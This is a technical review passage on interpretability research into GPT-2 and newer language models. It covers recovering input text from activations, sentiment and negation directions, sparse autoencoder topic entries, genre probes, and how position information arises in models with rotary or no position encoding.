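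Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a text from left to right, using the activations at every position in one layer. To find the first token, it runs candidates through the model until one reproduces the first activation. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. The theorem implies that the last activation alone also determines the text, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

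Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 small, again using the activations at every position but only from the last layer. For each token, they adjusted an artificial input vector until the model's output matched the known activation, then tested the vocabulary items closest to that vector. Their most thorough setting, which allows up to 10,000 candidates per token (a fifth of the vocabulary), recovered 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 candidates and fewer search steps, the rate was 66.9 percent. When they compared their method with the algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues on 100 prompts, that algorithm recovered all of them and was much faster.

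A token can be recovered exactly even if it accounts for a tiny share of the variance in activations. Suppose two equally common tokens differ by 0.001 in one coordinate, while context produces a total variance of 1 in the others. The token then accounts for less than 0.0001% of the variance. An algorithm that is given the earlier tokens can still distinguish the two, because it can compute the contribution of context exactly, and a difference of 0.001 is a thousand times the threshold that Nikolaou and colleagues used. A researcher comparing activations from unrelated texts would not detect so small an effect, because the contexts also differ.

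Słowikowski and Majewski's search recovered content words almost perfectly. Its errors were mostly on frequent function words with a preceding space, because many other tokens have nearly the same input vectors as these words. Function words also have the lowest self-similarity in Ethayarajh's results, but that is because their contexts vary so much.

The theorem also applies to topic and sentiment. If the last activation determines the whole text, it determines every property of that text, including ones GPT-2 never uses. So the fact that a topic can in principle be recovered from an activation is not evidence that GPT-2 has a direction for it. Evidence for a direction has to come from how simply the topic can be read out, whether the readout works on new texts with different words and lengths, and whether changing the activation along that direction changes GPT-2's predictions.

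## Tests of topic and sentiment structure in GPT-2

Sentiment has come closer to passing these tests in GPT-2 than any other property that texts can share. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a feature direction from negative to positive and checked it on words they had not used to find it. They then changed activations along this direction to see whether the predictions changed. Some of these experiments used GPT-2 small and others used larger Pythia models, so only part of the paper's evidence is about GPT-2.

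### A direction from matched prompts

The main GPT-2 experiments use one template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". Tigges and colleagues took the activations at the adjective. They used 55 adjectives to find the direction and kept 30 for testing.

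Every adjective comes after the same five words, so position cannot separate the two groups. Token identity separates them perfectly, because no adjective is in both. At the input, where an activation is just a token vector plus a position vector, the position vectors cancel and the difference between the group averages is

(average token vector of the positive adjectives) − (average token vector of the negative adjectives)

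A direction found there describes GPT-2's vocabulary, and nothing that the model has computed from context.

They found the direction in five ways: subtracting one group's average from the other's, sorting the activations into two clusters and joining the centres, training a linear probe, taking the leading principal component, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction so that swapping activations along it between a positive and a negative prompt changes the prediction as much as possible. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the five directions have cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and at most 0.02 with a random direction. But all five come from the same adjectives, so they might agree equally well on any other property that divided the two lists.

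The leading principal component can find sentiment here because position is constant. In whole passages, it would mainly find position in most layers.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the direction extends to new words by classifying each word according to the nearer of the two cluster centres. The adverbs come from a separate template about a traveller walking to a destination.

| After layer | New adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs |
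|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% | 32% |

The test sets are small. The percentages fit 12 adjectives, 12 verbs and 38 adverbs.

Token vectors alone can sort new adjectives by sentiment before GPT-2 has run any layer, so perfect accuracy on adjectives in later layers adds little. The adverbs are more informative. Their 50 percent accuracy at the input is what one would get if every adverb fell into the same cluster. That can happen even if positive and negative adverbs differ in the right direction, because the adverbs all come earlier in the prompt than the adjectives and belong to another word class, and a shift common to all of them can outweigh the difference in sentiment. By layer 6 most adverbs fall on the correct side, which suggests that the layers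 represent sentiment more similarly across word classes. After the last layer the method fails even on adjectives. Clustering finds the widest split whatever its cause, and the rogue dimensions probably cause it there.

The direction also works on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues measured how far tokens from OpenWebText lay along it in GPT-2 small's first layer, and asked GPT-4 to label samples as positive, neutral or negative. Among the most extreme 0.1 percent of tokens at each end, the direction matched GPT-4's label for 78 to 89 percent, depending on the method used to find it. This is good evidence that GPT-2 stores the sentiment of words in a simple form. It does not show that two reviews with similar activations share a sentiment, since token identity alone would produce the same result this early in the model.

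### Changing activations along the direction

A stronger test is to change only the sentiment part of an activation. If d is a direction of length 1, and h and h′ are activations at the same place in a positive and a negative prompt, directional patching replaces h with

h − (h·d)d + (h′·d)d

Everything at right angles to d stays unchanged. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues applied this to the attention heads that carry information from the adjective and verb to the end of the prompt. It reversed the model's preference between positive and negative completions in 58.3 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent when they exchanged those heads' information along all directions. Exchanging a single direction therefore caused more than half as many reversals as exchanging all of them. But the prompts still differ in their adjectives and verbs, so this shows that GPT-2 uses the sentiment of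 particular words.

Tigges and colleagues ran the test on real film reviews in Pythia-1.4b, not GPT-2. They took phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people rated the sentiment of every phrase, and formed 460 pairs with opposite sentiment and equal numbers of tokens. This holds length constant but lets the position of the sentiment words vary. The DAS direction, trained on the film template, reversed 53.5 percent of the model's answers, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction and 12 to 17 percent for the four simpler methods. DAS is trained to change outputs, so its advantage could come partly from finding a direction that changes the answers when manipulated but that the model doesn't normally use. They acknowledge this danger and kept the simpler methods as a check.

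### The same token in positive and negative texts

The best evidence comes from tokens that have no sentiment of their own. Suppose a comma stands at the same position in a positive and a negative text. Its token vector and position vector are the same in both, and so is anything that the layers compute from the current token and position alone. When the two activations are subtracted, all of this cancels:

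h(positive) − h(negative) = difference in what attention brought in from earlier tokens, and in what the layers computed from it

If the two activations differ consistently along the sentiment direction, neither position nor the current token can be the reason.

In GPT-2 small's film template, the second "movie", just before the end, is such a token, since it is the same word at the same position in every prompt. Tigges and colleagues found that two attention heads in layer 7 attend from this token to the adjective and the verb and write information at the token's position. Two heads in layers 8 and 9 then use that information. Changing what the layer-7 heads passed to these heads shifted the difference between the scores of positive and negative completions by 7 and 4 percent. The effects are modest and come from one template, but they did not occur at other token positions.

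The results for commas and full stops come from Pythia-2.8b, which has no learned position vectors. Each prompt describes two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and ends with a question about how one of them feels about an invitation. Swapping the information that attention takes from the commas after "loves parties" and "hates parties" cut the score difference by 37 percent. Swapping the phrases but not the commas cut it by 38 percent, so the neutral tokens mattered about as much as the words that express the preference. Full stops mattered more when irrelevant sentences separated the preference from the question. Their effect rose from 0.29 times that of the phrases before them with no extra tokens to 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens.

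Tigges and colleagues then tested the same model on natural reviews, keeping only reviews that contained a comma and that the model already classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1 percent. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Guessing would give 50 percent, so these drops are 76 and 36 percent of the above-chance accuracy, as the paper's abstract reports. Removing the direction everywhere also cut the score difference by 71 percent, and removing it only at commas cut it by 18 percent. By this measure, the effect at commas is about a quarter of the total effect, compared with about half when measured by accuracy.

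In another version of the experiment, they replaced each comma's whole activation with the average comma activation, which keeps the token component but discards everything specific to the review. Accuracy fell by 19 points. Removing one direction lowered accuracy by almost the same amount as removing all of the context at commas, so most of what the model uses from commas in this task probably lies along that direction.

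Holding the token fixed rules out effects of the current token but not of earlier ones. Attention could copy information about "hates" to the comma, and the party prompts use so few verbs that a marker for specific words would be enough there. Word-by-word copying is an unlikely explanation for the reviews, because they use many different words and one direction still affects the answers. The comma could still hold something simple, such as a running total of how positive the preceding words are.

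Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in GPT-2 small in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then swapped the activations at the first full stop of two prompts. For example, they might move the activation from the full stop after "Ben is purple" to the one after "Dave is nice", and ask whether Ben is purple. The answers most often matched the prompt the activation came from when the swap was made in layer 4. Swapping the activations at the words of the first sentence had a large effect in the first layers, but this had mostly gone by layer 4. This fits the idea that GPT-2 moves content from a sentence to the full stop after it.

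They also report that full stops and question marks are both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of the model's twelve layers. When they set all other activations to zero in layers 7 to 11, accuracy stayed high. However, the question mark ends the prompt, and if the model answers there, the final activation must become sufficient by the last layer whatever its token. The exchange at the first full stop is better evidence. Fine-tuning may also have encouraged the behaviour, which is not universal. Chauhan and colleagues found one such layer out of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma.

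### Negation

If GPT-2 only added up the sentiment of individual words, a negation would have no systematic effect on the words after it. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", and measured each word's activation along the sentiment direction across layers. Between layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small, the value changed sign for 78 to 100 percent of the words, depending on the method. Each comparison uses the same token and position but different layers, and GPT-2's representation of a word changes with depth, so the sign changes could come from depth rather than negation. Comparing the same words in sentences without a negation would separate the two explanations.

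They did make one such comparison, for a neuron in layer 3. The neuron responds to "hesitate" in "I would not hesitate" but not in "I would always hesitate", although the word is fourth in both phrases. The difference comes mainly from three attention heads in layers 1 and 3 and from the MLP step in layer 2. The neuron writes along the sentiment direction. Here GPT-2 combines two words into a sentiment that neither has alone, but the evidence is limited to one neuron and one phrase.

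Two newer studies disagree about where GPT-2 processes negation. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, swapped activations between paired sentences in GPT-2 small and measured the effect with a sentiment probe on the final layer. In layers 0 to 3, the effect of a sentiment word hardly depended on its context, as expected if those layers mostly represent token identity. For 8,000 pairs meant to test context, including negation and sarcasm, layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46 percent of the total effect and layers 0 to 3 for 15 percent.

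Several of those pairs change the sentiment word, for example from "incredible" to "abysmal", so they test token identity as well as context. The effect grows steadily towards the layer that the probe reads. If the exchange included the position that the probe reads, almost any property should show this growth, because less of the original computation is left to undo the change.

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, place negation in layers 4 to 6. They compared the probability of the same next word after affirmative and negated beginnings, using 12,000 pairs that differ only in the negation. Inserting "not" moves later words by one position, but this should hardly matter, since averaging ten neighbouring position vectors does little harm to GPT-2 small. Token identity is a bigger problem in the sentences about ability, which they used for most of their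 analysis of individual heads. If the next word is "jump", the activation before it may be at "can" in one version and "cannot" in the other.

Switching off the most influential heads made GPT-2 less sensitive to negation in the study's own sentences but slightly more sensitive in an outside collection of 360 pairs. Switching off random heads had no comparable effect in either set, so the influential heads do affect how GPT-2 handles negation, but their effect varies with the sentences. The two studies also used different measures, a sentiment probe in one and next-word probabilities in the other, and neither tested whether the effect depends on a shared sentiment direction.

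### How much of a sentiment difference is shared

In the most direct follow-up, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested versions of three newer models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They had GPT-4o write 3,536 texts about 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome in eight styles, such as formal or child-friendly. In each model, they subtracted the activation of each negative text from that of its positive partner. Averaged over the styles in one family, the differences for new events had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with the direction from the training events. In individual pairs, though, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference.

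Averaging explains the gap. If the shared direction makes up 20 percent of the squared length and the rest is unrelated from one event to the next, averaging over the 33 test events shrinks the unrelated part from 0.8 to about 0.024. The average then has a cosine of √(0.2/0.224) = 0.94 with the shared direction. So the averages can match almost perfectly even when the effect in each pair is modest.

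Matching texts by event controls for subject matter, but the positive and negative texts still differ in words and often in length. A sentence about a bad outcome is more likely to contain words like "delays" or "confusing", and those words recur across events. When Du and colleagues averaged activations over each text, the shared direction could partly reflect this difference in vocabulary. The current token affects their last-token results less, since most such sentences end in a full stop, but they did not hold that token's position constant. They could also still detect a text's style after removing the shared direction, so differences in sentiment do not take quite the same form in every kind of writing.

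### Seven kinds of text in GPT-2's sparse autoencoders

The most detailed GPT-2 experiments on topic and category come from a series of blog posts by one author, who passed GPT-2 small's activations through public SAEs with 24,576 entries. The first round used 70 texts, ten in each of seven categories: Python code, mathematics, web addresses, social media posts, formal writing, conversation and languages other than English. To find an entry specific to each category, the author scored entries by the number of texts in the category that activated them above a threshold, minus the number outside it.

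Every category had at least one such entry, but the tokens that activated these entries suggest that they respond to symbols, as an explanation based on token identity predicts. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected as too reliant on a language model, reports that the mathematics entry responded mainly to operators such as "+" and "=", including in code. The Python entry responded to sequences like "):" at the end of a function definition.

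*a black box made less opaque part 2* tests the idea with 241 texts that express the same content in different forms. For example, a subtraction appears as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The selection compared each group only with other categories, so an entry for arithmetic in any form could have ranked top for all three forms, but this rarely happened. The five most selective entries for one form had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared entries divided by the number that appear in at least one set) of 0.13 with those for another form of the same topic. Two sets of five that share one entry score 1/9, or 0.11, so the typical overlap was about one entry in five.

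The author got a different result when comparing all 24,576 entries together. The overall profiles of two forms had an average cosine of 0.50 when the topic was the same and 0.14 when the topics differed. The post concludes that the most selective entries reflect form, while the whole profile reflects meaning.

Shared words could explain much of the second result. "I think the meeting went pretty well today" and "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today" count as two forms of one topic. They share seven of nine tokens, counting the full stop, so the cosine between their token counts would be 0.78. GPT-2's SAEs have many entries for single tokens, so such texts will have similar profiles even if no entry represents a topic. Forms with no shared tokens, such as "8-3" and "Eight minus three", would be a fairer test, but the averages combine them with the others.

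Position could contribute too. The simple arithmetic texts are only a few tokens long in every form, and the formal sentences are longer, so the range of positions differs between the categories. If the profiles include the first token, its weight differs too.

The author has moderate to high confidence in the method but low confidence that the findings apply to modern models. He or she describes the activation threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and "topic" as a coarse human label rather than evidence of usable meaning. The author also concedes that the specific wording of the first 70 texts influenced the entries found in them. The author tried to connect the entries to behaviour but failed because GPT-2 small could barely do arithmetic and continued "2+2" with more copies of "+2". The first analysis found almost no selective entries until the author corrected two errors: including padding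 tokens in the averages, and averaging activations before passing them through the SAE.

A third post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, repeats the comparison in Gemma 2 9B and finds the same preference for form among selective entries, so the effect is not unique to GPT-2.

Changes of form alone can also affect the similarity of GPT-2's activations. In a larger set of generated sentences, with ten subjects and twelve attributes such as tone or language, writing everything in lower case was among the attributes that affected cosine similarity in GPT-2 small most consistently. Lower case barely changes a sentence's meaning, but it replaces many of its tokens.

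### Text genre in Mistral-7B

Researchers sometimes cite successful classification as evidence that a model represents what kind of text it is processing. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on Mistral-7B activations averaged over each text. On passages that Mistral had generated, the classifiers distinguished five genres, including code, narrative and instructions, with an F1 score of up to 0.98. (F1 combines the share of a genre's texts that the classifier finds with the share of texts it assigns to that genre that belong there, and its maximum is 1.) On a collection of web pages with eight genres, the best score was 0.71.

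The researchers did not match vocabulary between genres. Code has brackets and semicolons, and instructions have words like "add" and "click", so a classifier that only counted words would also do well. Activations averaged over a text also reflect its word counts. Chunks of the same generated text may have been in both the training and test data, in which case the classifier could use names and phrases they share.

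As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same classifiers on a copy of Mistral with random parameters, and these classifiers did worse. They take this as a sign that their original classifiers do not rely on spurious correlations. The control accounts for some word information, since random token vectors still distinguish one word from another. But trained token vectors also place related words close together, so what a classifier learns from "stir" can also apply to "whisk". The classifiers could therefore do better on the trained model because of its token vectors alone. Comparing each layer with the average input vector would be more informative. The scores do rise with depth, which suggests that later layers add something useful, though not necessarily a representation of genre.

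### Entries that stay active across a text

A topic usually lasts longer than a word, so duration offers another way to look for it. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar activations are at two positions τ tokens apart in the same text:

c(τ) = average of φ(T − τ)·φ(T)

Here φ is an activation after centring and scaling, and T is a reference position. At the input, subtracting the average at each position removes the position vector exactly. The remaining similarity depends on how often the same or similar tokens recur at a given distance, so even this measure is initially a measure of vocabulary. In later layers, the similarity lasts over longer distances.

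They then counted how many consecutive tokens each SAE entry stayed active for in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. They also trained a GPT-2-style model, but only on artificial sequences. Entries stayed active for longer in deeper layers, except near the final layer, and layers with longer runs also had similarity that lasted longer.

An entry that stays active through twenty different words can't be responding to just one of them, so long runs are good evidence that an entry responds to something beyond the current token. They are weaker evidence that it isn't responding to position. The position entries that Chughtai and Lau found in GPT-2 small's input respond to ranges of neighbouring positions, so someone who measured only run length could mistake them for topics.

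To check whether frequent entries have long runs just by chance, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens' activations within each text, which preserves how often each entry is active. Most of the growth with depth disappeared, so frequency cannot explain it. Shuffling would also break up the runs of a position entry, so this test doesn't distinguish position from topic. They also subtracted each text's average activation before measuring similarity, and the link with run length remained strong. A topic that lasts for the whole text is part of that average, so the remaining similarity must come from shorter-lived content, such as that of a sentence or a paragraph.

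Removing a single persistent entry from the activations lowered their similarity by 3 to 13 percent, compared with at most 0.7 percent for a short-lived entry. When the reference token was just past the end of the run, where the entry was no longer active, this effect fell by more than 80 percent in Gemma 2 2B, but by only a little over half in Llama-3-8B and less than half in Qwen3-8B. About two thirds of it remained in Pythia-160M, the model closest in size to GPT-2 small. The effect should have vanished there if the entry's activity were the whole cause, so in several of the models the removed direction probably also contributed to similarity where the entry was not active. None of these experiments matched vocabulary or identified the persistent entries as topics.

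### What each design excludes

In GPT-2, a test of sentiment structure compares the same token at the same position, but no test of topic structure does. The table lists what each result supports, given what the test holds constant.

| Result | Model | Position held constant | Current token held constant | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at adjectives | GPT-2 small | Yes | No | A surface effect at the input and a mixed effect later |
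| Sentiment at the second "movie" | GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes | Structure beyond token and position, in one template |
| Sentiment at commas in reviews | Pythia-2.8b | Yes, by changing one text at a time | Yes | Structure beyond token and position |
| Facts at the first full stop | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | Approximately | Yes | Structure beyond token and position, possibly due to fine-tuning |
| Shared direction in Du and colleagues | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | No | Mostly, at the last token | A mixed effect |
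| Selective SAE entries for categories | GPT-2 small | No | No | A surface effect |
| Whole SAE profiles grouped by topic | GPT-2 small | No | No | A mixed effect, with shared words unmeasured |
| Genre classification | Mistral-7B | No | No | A mixed effect |
| Persistent SAE entries | Five models, none of them GPT-2 | Only partly | No, but long runs span different tokens | Structure beyond the current token, not shown to be topic |

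## Models without learned position vectors

Most recent language models add no position vector to their input, so the vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token. The token "goal", for example, enters as the same vector at position 5 and at position 500. Attention then makes the activations depend on position, though more weakly than in GPT-2 and mostly near the start of a text, so researchers can't ignore position entirely.

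### Rotary encoding

*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) describes rotary position encoding as the dominant method and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-v3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it. It acts only inside attention. Before a head compares the query from position i with the key from position j, it splits each vector into pairs of coordinates and turns every pair through an angle proportional to the position. If R(i) is the rotation for position i, then

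(R(i)q)·(R(j)k) = q·R(j − i)k

The attention score therefore depends on the contents of q and k and on the distance between the two tokens, but not directly on their positions in the text. No position vector is added to the residual stream. BLOOM uses a simpler method that lowers the score in proportion to distance.

### Position components in BLOOM and Llama 2

Song and Zhong applied their split into position, text and remainder to BLOOM and Llama 2. The relative norm of the position component averages 0.84 in GPT-2 on OpenWebText. In BLOOM it is 0.30 on the same data and 0.31 on WikiText, and in Llama 2 it is 0.14 on OpenWebText, 0.07 on WikiText and 0.21 on GitHub code. Squaring the norms gives the variance ratio along the strongest directions, which is roughly 0.5 to 4 percent in Llama 2 and about 70 percent in GPT-2.

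Some of this gap may come from the denominator, because leaving out the first token does not remove the massive activations that some models have at full stops and line breaks. If one activation in 500 were thirty times as long as the rest, it would account for 64 percent of the total squared length and dominate the strongest direction. The relative norm would then be small even if position mattered a good deal at ordinary tokens.

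Song and Zhong also report that on WikiText, Llama 2's text components have an average cosine of 0.47 between different documents, almost as high as the 0.60 within documents. Text components sum to zero, so such a high average is hard to explain unless a few texts have very long components pointing the other way. This also suggests occasional massive values, which would produce such components.

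Position and text also overlap more in BLOOM and Llama 2 than in GPT-2. The cosine measure of this overlap is about 0.15 in BLOOM and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2, compared with roughly 0.05 in GPT-2. The cross terms in the inner product of two activations may therefore be too large to ignore. Removing every direction that encodes position would also remove more of the differences between texts than it would in GPT-2.

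### How absolute position gets in

The causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the number of tokens available to attend to depends on position even if the attention scores do not. The token at position 0 can attend only to itself, while the one at position 9 can attend to ten tokens. Llama's software puts the same start marker before every text. If a head spreads its attention evenly, and b is the vector that the marker passes to tokens attending to it, the head adds b/2 at position 1, b/10 at position 9 and b/500 at position 499. The marker's contribution therefore changes a lot from one position to the next at the start of a text, and very little later.

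Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, show that even without a fixed marker, a head's average output depends on position if the head weights some tokens more than others. In a simplified version of their argument, each token's score is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The head weights tokens by the exponential of their scores and outputs the weighted average score. At position 0 only one token is available, so the average output over many texts is 0. At position 1 it is about 0.36, and at later positions it approaches 1. If the head weighted all tokens equally, the average would be 0 at every position.

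*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) cites a proof that the first attention layer of a model with no position encoding can recover positions perfectly from the causal mask, but finds that such models develop position information slowly in training. In the experiments of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), a network with only a causal mask learned to favour the beginning of a sequence but could not learn to favour the end.

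*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports how well probes could predict a token's position from its activation in encoders that have no causal mask. R² was between 0.06 and 0.32 with rotary encoding, depending on the layer, but reached 0.99 with added position vectors.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, found single coordinates of the residual stream that vary with position. They averaged activations over 2,000 random strings, each 1,000 tokens long, and dropped the first 30 positions because values there are often huge. In most layers of every causal model they tested, some coordinates, such as coordinate 213 in Mistral-7B, rose or fell steadily with position, whatever position encoding the model used.

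They also tested where this information comes from. In Mistral-7B, they changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the tokens of one entry in a long list could not attend to anything before that entry. Attention to the entry in layers 15 to 20 rose, even for entries in the middle of the list, which normally receive little attention. Since the mask and the rotary encoding in those later layers were unchanged, the residual stream must have carried the difference. Giving the entry the rotary positions of the first entry did not have this effect and made retrieval worse for entries near the end.

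### Measuring absolute position in attention

The most detailed attempt to trace these effects is *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* by Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026). For each attention head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of query position i and key position j and predicted the attention between them in two ways. The first regression has a separate parameter for every distance i − j, so it can fit any effect of relative position. The second adds i and j themselves. The measure of absolute position is the improvement in fit:

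ΔR² = R²(distance, i and j) − R²(distance only)

A linear term for distance would not be enough, because rotary encoding produces sums of cosines, and the regression could attribute the unexplained part to absolute position. The measure could still largely miss an effect that oscillated along the text, as GPT-2's helix does, because i and j provide only one number beyond their distance, and that number enters linearly.

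The mean ΔR² across heads is only 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, although one Mistral head reaches 0.24. In a smaller Llama model, ΔR² is about the same for random tokens as for Wikipedia text, so it doesn't depend on content.

Ruscio and colleagues distinguish two sources. The first is the causal mask. Attention weights are normalised to sum to 1, and under the mask the normalising sum for the query at position i has i + 1 terms, so it changes with position. The second is position information already in the residual stream, from which the model computes queries and keys. To separate the two, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask, which gives every query's sum the same number of terms, and attributed whatever remained to the residual stream. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

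| Query positions | ΔR² with the causal mask | ΔR² without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Absolute position matters most for the first five tokens, and its effect is small after about 25.

They then measured how much of the residual-stream component comes from the first token. With the mask in place, the activation at position 0 depends only on the start marker, just as it depends only on the first token in GPT-2. This activation was identical across eight prompts after every layer they checked, and its length reached 593, about 14 times that of a typical activation. Replacing the marker's input vector with that of a random token lowered ΔR² for the first five positions from 0.115 to 0.068. The marker therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the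 residual-stream component at these positions, or 16 percent of the full effect there with the mask in place.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the other 60 percent to two sources that they did not isolate. One is the interaction of layer normalisation with position-dependent activations further into the text. The other is the output that attention, with its rotated queries and keys, adds to the residual stream over many layers.

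Other interventions had less consistent effects. Replacing the activation at position 0 with an average from the middle of the text lowered ΔR² by 22 percent when done at one layer, but raised it by 28 percent when done at every layer. The researchers suggest that replacing it at every layer made a normally constant activation vary between prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the single direction that best predicts position lowered ΔR² by only 3 percent, so one direction does not hold most of the position information.

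Measuring without the causal mask makes the 40 percent figure less reliable. Position 0 can then attend to the whole text, so its activation no longer depends only on the marker. Removing the mask also removes any position information it would have added to the residual stream in earlier layers. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the mask adds a lot, so the method probably understates the residual stream's role.

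The published shares also conflict. The residual-stream component makes up 35 percent of the total in Llama-3.2-3B, yet its share in each layer is between 50 and 70 percent. An overall share has to lie within the range of the layer shares if both come from the same measurements. The regression's target is also in some doubt. The paper describes it as the attention scores before normalisation. In the first layer these scores can't depend on the mask, yet removing the mask halved the effect in Mistral's first layer, so the regression probably used the normalised weights.

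### The first few tokens and the "tail" in LLaMa

Dong and colleagues trained versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different position encodings and averaged the activations at each position over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages. By layer 7, the averages differed throughout the text. Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B show the same first-layer pattern.

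Dong and colleagues conclude that the first few tokens act as anchors for computing the positions of later tokens. To test this, they removed either everything that the first four or so tokens pass on through attention or only its position component, then compared the average activations at later positions with the originals.

| Model | Original perplexity | Everything removed: cosine, perplexity | Position component removed: cosine, perplexity |
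|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no position encoding | 7.56 | −0.16, over 1,000 | −0.18, over 1,000 |
| TinyLlama, rotary | 6.06 | 0.84, 11.98 | 0.17, over 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 0.75, 16.27 | 0.21, over 1,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 0.98, 9.51 | 0.74, 217 |

The model without position encoding clearly depends on its first tokens. In the rotary models, removing everything does much less damage than removing only the position component, probably because the latter leaves the overall mean in its place. Later tokens attend heavily to the first one, so they receive a large amount of a vector they don't normally get from it. The collapse in the rotary models may therefore have little to do with position. The high cosines in the middle column aren't conclusive either, because the averages include the overall mean.

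Ning and colleagues found a related pattern in the original LLaMa-7B. They scaled and averaged the activations as they had for GPT-2, using 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens. In PCA plots of the middle layers, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. The tail appears only in the first few components, whereas GPT-2's curve extends over at least six. They could not tell whether rotary encoding causes it or whether attention outputs converge as the number of earlier tokens grows.

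Convergence alone could produce something similar. Suppose attention averages all the tokens so far, and each token contributes a shared vector of squared length 1 plus unrelated variation of squared length 10. Averaging n tokens divides the squared length of the unrelated part by n, so outputs from two unrelated texts have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 10/n), which is 0.09 for one token, 0.5 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. Outputs from long texts would be more alike than outputs from short ones even without any position signal, although subtracting the shared vector would remove the effect.

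A model can also form a curve like GPT-2's when one is useful. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B's average activations in layers 18 to 22 form a smooth spiral when sorted by the number of characters since the last line break. Matching texts by token position would not control for this character count.

### Why nearby positions look alike

Causal attention also makes neighbouring activations in the same text similar. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, explain this by overlap, since the token at position 20 draws on almost the same earlier tokens as the one at position 19. If attention is uniform and the vectors being averaged are unrelated, the cosine between the outputs at positions i and i − d is

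√((i − d + 1)/(i + 1))

Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* and point out that the effect of distance fades in long texts. At a distance of ten positions, the cosine is 0.71 at position 19 but 0.995 at position 1,000.

Zuo and colleagues tested the idea on small networks without position encoding, using strings of up to about 22 characters. They measured how often a position's activation was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier positions, where chance would give 50 percent. The rate rose from 48 percent at the input to 98 percent after one layer in untrained networks, and from 54 to 89 percent in trained ones. The rate stayed near 50 percent in networks without a causal mask.

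Some newer models, such as Kimi K3, have no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text, and alternate these with layers that give more weight to recent tokens. If a layer averages only the last w tokens, the cosine at distance d becomes 1 − d/w up to distance w and zero beyond it, regardless of text length. Dawes and colleagues trained models of this kind with up to 350 million parameters and found that the similarity between neighbours increased with training and depth. They also cite earlier work in which probes could not recover absolute position from such models.

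This overlap raises similarity within a text but not between two separate texts, which have no earlier tokens in common. Similar activations along a text may therefore reflect the overlap rather than a lasting topic. A fair baseline would be the similarity between activations the same distance apart in a sequence of random tokens.

### Which controls still matter

Excluding the first token is as important in these models as in GPT-2. In Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, Ruscio and colleagues found that the outsized attention follows the start marker when it moves to position 8, so the marker should be excluded wherever it appears. Ning and colleagues found that almost any token's activation vector becomes very long at position 0 in LLaMa-7B, so that position should be excluded too.

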